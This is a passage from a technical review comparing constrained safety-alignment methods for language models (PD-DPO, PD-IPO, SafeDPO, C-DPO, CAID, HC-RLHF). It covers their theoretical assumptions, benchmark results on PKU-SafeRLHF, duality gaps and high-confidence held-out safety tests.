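The table omits data coverage and the known cap on λ, so PD-DPO's conditions look less demanding than they are. The cap seems to matter little in practice. Wei and colleagues set it to 5, 10, 20 and 30 and got identical results, because λ never reached 5.

The model counts are for a developer who starts with nothing, although the C-DPO and MoCAN experiments used public reward and cost models. The last column also mixes different problems, because SafeDPO is the only method in the table that targets the hard constraint.

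### Collecting new data and dropping Bradley–Terry

O-PD-DPO, the online version, removes the coverage condition by collecting new preference pairs in every round. The current model and a fixed baseline model both answer new prompts, and labellers compare the answers for helpfulness and harm. A bonus in the loss makes the model more likely to produce answers that appear in few pairs.

Wei and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 possible answers to each, repeated 20 times. The stored data barely covered the best permitted answers, so PD-DPO failed to find them, while O-PD-DPO did better and met the cost limit. O-PD-DPO used 24 new comparisons of each kind per round for 5,000 rounds. With the simulation's other settings, the theorem's formula would require about 84 billion per round. The simulation therefore supports the idea of exploration but does not meet the theorem's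 conditions. Wei and colleagues have not yet built the online methods for language models.

PD-IPO removes the Bradley–Terry assumption, a step Huang and colleagues had named as a direction for future work on MoCAN and PeCAN. It replaces the reward of an answer with the probability that labellers prefer it to a random answer from the reference model, and the cost with the probability that they judge it more harmful than such a random answer. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and a squared loss trains the model towards finite log-ratio gaps, as in IPO.

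The safety limit is then relative to the reference model. The experiments used a limit of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. In the two-answer example, where the reference model is unsafe half the time, a limit of 0.4 permits 24% unsafe answers. If the reference model were unsafe 90% of the time, the same limit would permit 64%. A developer who starts from an unsafe model could satisfy the constraint and still end up with a dangerous model.

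PD-IPO's bound has no exponential factor for large scores, but it depends on the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y). The proof caps this ratio at e^((1 + 2ρ)/β), which is about 5 × 10²¹ with the experiments' settings. The online version removes this dependence by sampling fresh answers from the current model.

### Results with fixed multipliers

Wei and colleagues trained three base models, Alpaca-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used version 1.0 of the Beaver judges. The table gives the average cost and reward for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. A lower cost means safer responses.

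| Method | Llama3 cost | Llama3 reward | Qwen2.5 cost | Qwen2.5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| DPO on harm labels | −5.7 | −3.2 | −5.0 | 0.2 |
| SACPO | 0.2 | −1.4 | −6.8 | 2.3 |
| SafeDPO | −13.0 | 1.1 | −8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | −5.6 | 3.6 | −5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 2 | −12.2 | 2.8 | −7.4 | 2.7 |
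| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | −13.6 | 2.6 | −8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | −16.1 | 6.2 | −17.1 | 3.2 |

Every PD-DPO and PD-IPO model in this table had a fixed multiplier λ, so the table provides no evidence about dual updates. It does show that developers can use λ to trade helpfulness for safety, a setting that SafeDPO's labels don't offer. Raising λ from 1 to 3 made both PD-DPO models safer and less helpful.

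SafeDPO came close to PD-DPO with λ = 3, as it did in Liu and Yan's drift tests. Their costs were almost the same, but PD-DPO's reward was 1.5 points higher on Llama3 and 1.0 higher on Qwen2.5. The 95% intervals extend up to about one point from each score, but they reflect only the choice of test prompts, since each result comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues left out SafeDPO's initial supervised training on the dataset so that all methods started from the same model. They did not test C-DPO.

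SACPO's results are harder to explain, because for a fixed λ it has the same loss as PD-DPO. Its setting corresponds to λ = 4, yet on Llama3 it produced a much less safe model than PD-DPO did with λ = 2 or 3. The training set-up is probably the cause. For Llama3 and Qwen2.5, Wei and colleagues trained every method for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but otherwise kept the original settings. The listed batch sizes are 32 pairs per chip for SACPO and 8 for PD-DPO, so PD-DPO would get four times as many updates on the same number of chips.

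The common learning rate of 10⁻⁶ probably hurt PeCAN even more. PeCAN trains small added matrices (LoRA) and normally uses 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times higher. Its scores barely differ from the reference model's, as expected if it had hardly trained. SafeDPO already used 10⁻⁶ by default.

PD-IPO has the lowest cost on both models and the highest reward on Llama3, but it was trained on different data. It samples new answers from the reference model and estimates each preference probability from 1,000 comparisons. People could hardly supply that many labels, and an automatic judge similar to the Beaver models would give PD-IPO an advantage in the evaluation.

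Wei and colleagues' implementation also departs from the theory by using the average log-probability per token in the loss, instead of the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the whole answer's log-probability must then change 200 times as much to reach the same target, as if β were 0.0005 instead of 0.1. PD-IPO's strong results therefore do not directly test the objective in its proof.

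### What happened when the multiplier changed

For Alpaca-7B, Wei and colleagues also trained PD-DPO-adaLag, which starts from the finished PD-DPO model with λ = 2 and updates λ during further training. This took only 20 steps of 16 pairs each and less than an hour. λ rose at first and then fell. The resulting model was nearly as safe as PD-DPO with λ fixed at 3 (an average cost of −10.1 versus −10.6) and had a higher average reward (2.4 versus 0.1).

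The gain may not come from the changing multiplier, because PD-DPO-adaLag also had extra training, a larger batch and a lower learning rate. The published ablations vary the limit, the cap on λ and the quality of the helpful model, but none tests 20 more steps with λ held at 2. The theorem also requires the network to minimise the loss for each new λ, which it cannot have done in so few steps.

Changing the cost limit had a large and consistent effect:

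| Limit | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | −12.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.20 | −10.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.24 | −7.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.28 | −3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1.40 | −0.8 | 8.1 |

This is the best evidence for the dual updates, because a developer can adjust the trade-off without repeating the two long training stages. But the limit is not in the same units as the Beaver cost, so a developer who wanted an average cost of −5 would have to try several limits, much as a SACPO user tries several multipliers.

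Wei and colleagues also tested the Alpaca models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. PD-DPO showed a clear trade-off between reward and cost as λ varied. In an earlier version of the paper, PD-DPO and PD-DPO-adaLag beat every other method on TruthfulQA but did worse than Beaver-v3 from Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF. The version 1.0 judges are probably biased towards Beaver-v3. None of the three test sets is designed to measure over-refusal.

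Another experiment varied the amount of helpfulness data. With λ = 3, cutting the data from about 27,000 pairs to 1% of that lowered the reward only from 0.1 to −0.7, while the average cost fell from −10.6 to −12.1. On this dataset, the first stage seems to need only a rough helpful model.

### What the simpler methods save

| Method | Passes over the data | Labels | Main settings added to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
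| SafeDPO | 3 | Helpfulness, safe or unsafe | Margin Δ |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | 6 | Helpfulness, harm | λ |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | 6, plus 320 pairs | Helpfulness, harm, safe or unsafe | Limit; starting value, step size, minimum and maximum of λ; length of the extra stage |
| C-DPO | Up to 45 | Reward and cost scores | Limit; starting value and step size of λ; number of rounds |

SafeDPO needs half as much preference training as PD-DPO and has one extra setting. The saving is smaller if the developer already has a helpful model, because PD-DPO can then skip its first stage. The reference model cancels out of PD-DPO's second-stage loss, so that stage needs only two language models in memory. However, PD-DPO-adaLag needs the reference model again for its weights.

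PD-DPO-adaLag needs less training than C-DPO because it starts from a trained model. Each of C-DPO's 15 rounds could require a full DPO run, while PD-DPO-adaLag makes its adjustments on about 1% of the number of pairs in one pass. The extra work that explicit dual updates add to PD-DPO with a fixed λ is therefore mostly in tuning and in measuring safety reliably.

### When the network cannot represent the best policy

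PD-DPO's proof assumes that the model can represent every policy. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a network can represent only some of them. Strong duality can then fail, leaving a duality gap between the minimum of the dual function and the best result the network can achieve.

Suppose a network can represent only two policies, one with reward 1 and average cost +1, and one with reward 0 and average cost −1. The cost limit is 0, and there is no KL penalty. Only the second policy meets the limit, so the best possible reward is 0. For a multiplier λ, the two policies score 1 − λ and λ. The dual function is the larger of these scores, and its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.5. Dual updates would keep switching between the two policies, and neither is a good compromise. An equal mixture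 would reach a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0, but a developer would have to deploy both models.

Zhang and colleagues bound this gap. They also bound how far the trained model can fall short in reward and safety when λ is close to its best value. Their method, CAID, alternates between training the network for the current λ and updating λ. They show that CAID can find the best constrained model up to an error that depends on how well the network approximates an arbitrary policy, so a more flexible network should have a smaller gap.

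CAID uses reward and cost models, and according to Wei and colleagues, its analysis does not account for errors from learning those models from preference data. PD-DPO's analysis accounts for errors in the data but not for the limits of the network. Training a real model involves both kinds of error, and neither bound covers them together.

### Testing safety on held-out prompts

The other route to a guarantee is to test the finished model. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains with reinforcement learning under a deliberately strict constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. Finally, the model answers the held-out prompts, and a cost model scores the answers. The model passes if

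average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ limit

Here m is the number of held-out prompts, and t depends on the chosen error rate δ. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. HC-RLHF therefore has at most a probability δ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 prompts, t is about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 16.7, as in C-DPO's main experiment, the measured average must be at least 0.34 below the limit. C-DPO's model with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58. If it had the same average on these 4,000 prompts, it would pass with a limit of zero, even though probably more than a third of its answers were unsafe.

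The proof assumes that the average over the held-out prompts is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those held out. It also assumes that the cost model's scores are correct. This assumption is especially weak because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to place zero between safe and unsafe answers. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure.

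In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result fits the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it. Every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. In comparisons on only 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It judged them safer 46% of the time and less safe 29% of the time.

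The proof of the final test does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so the test would work for SafeDPO, C-DPO or PD-DPO. It could also use a yes-or-no safety label in place of the cost, which would limit the share of unsafe answers directly. But the test becomes unreliable if the developer keeps trying new models until one passes. With δ = 0.1, if ten models each had an average cost just above the limit and the developer tested each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one would pass is about 65%.
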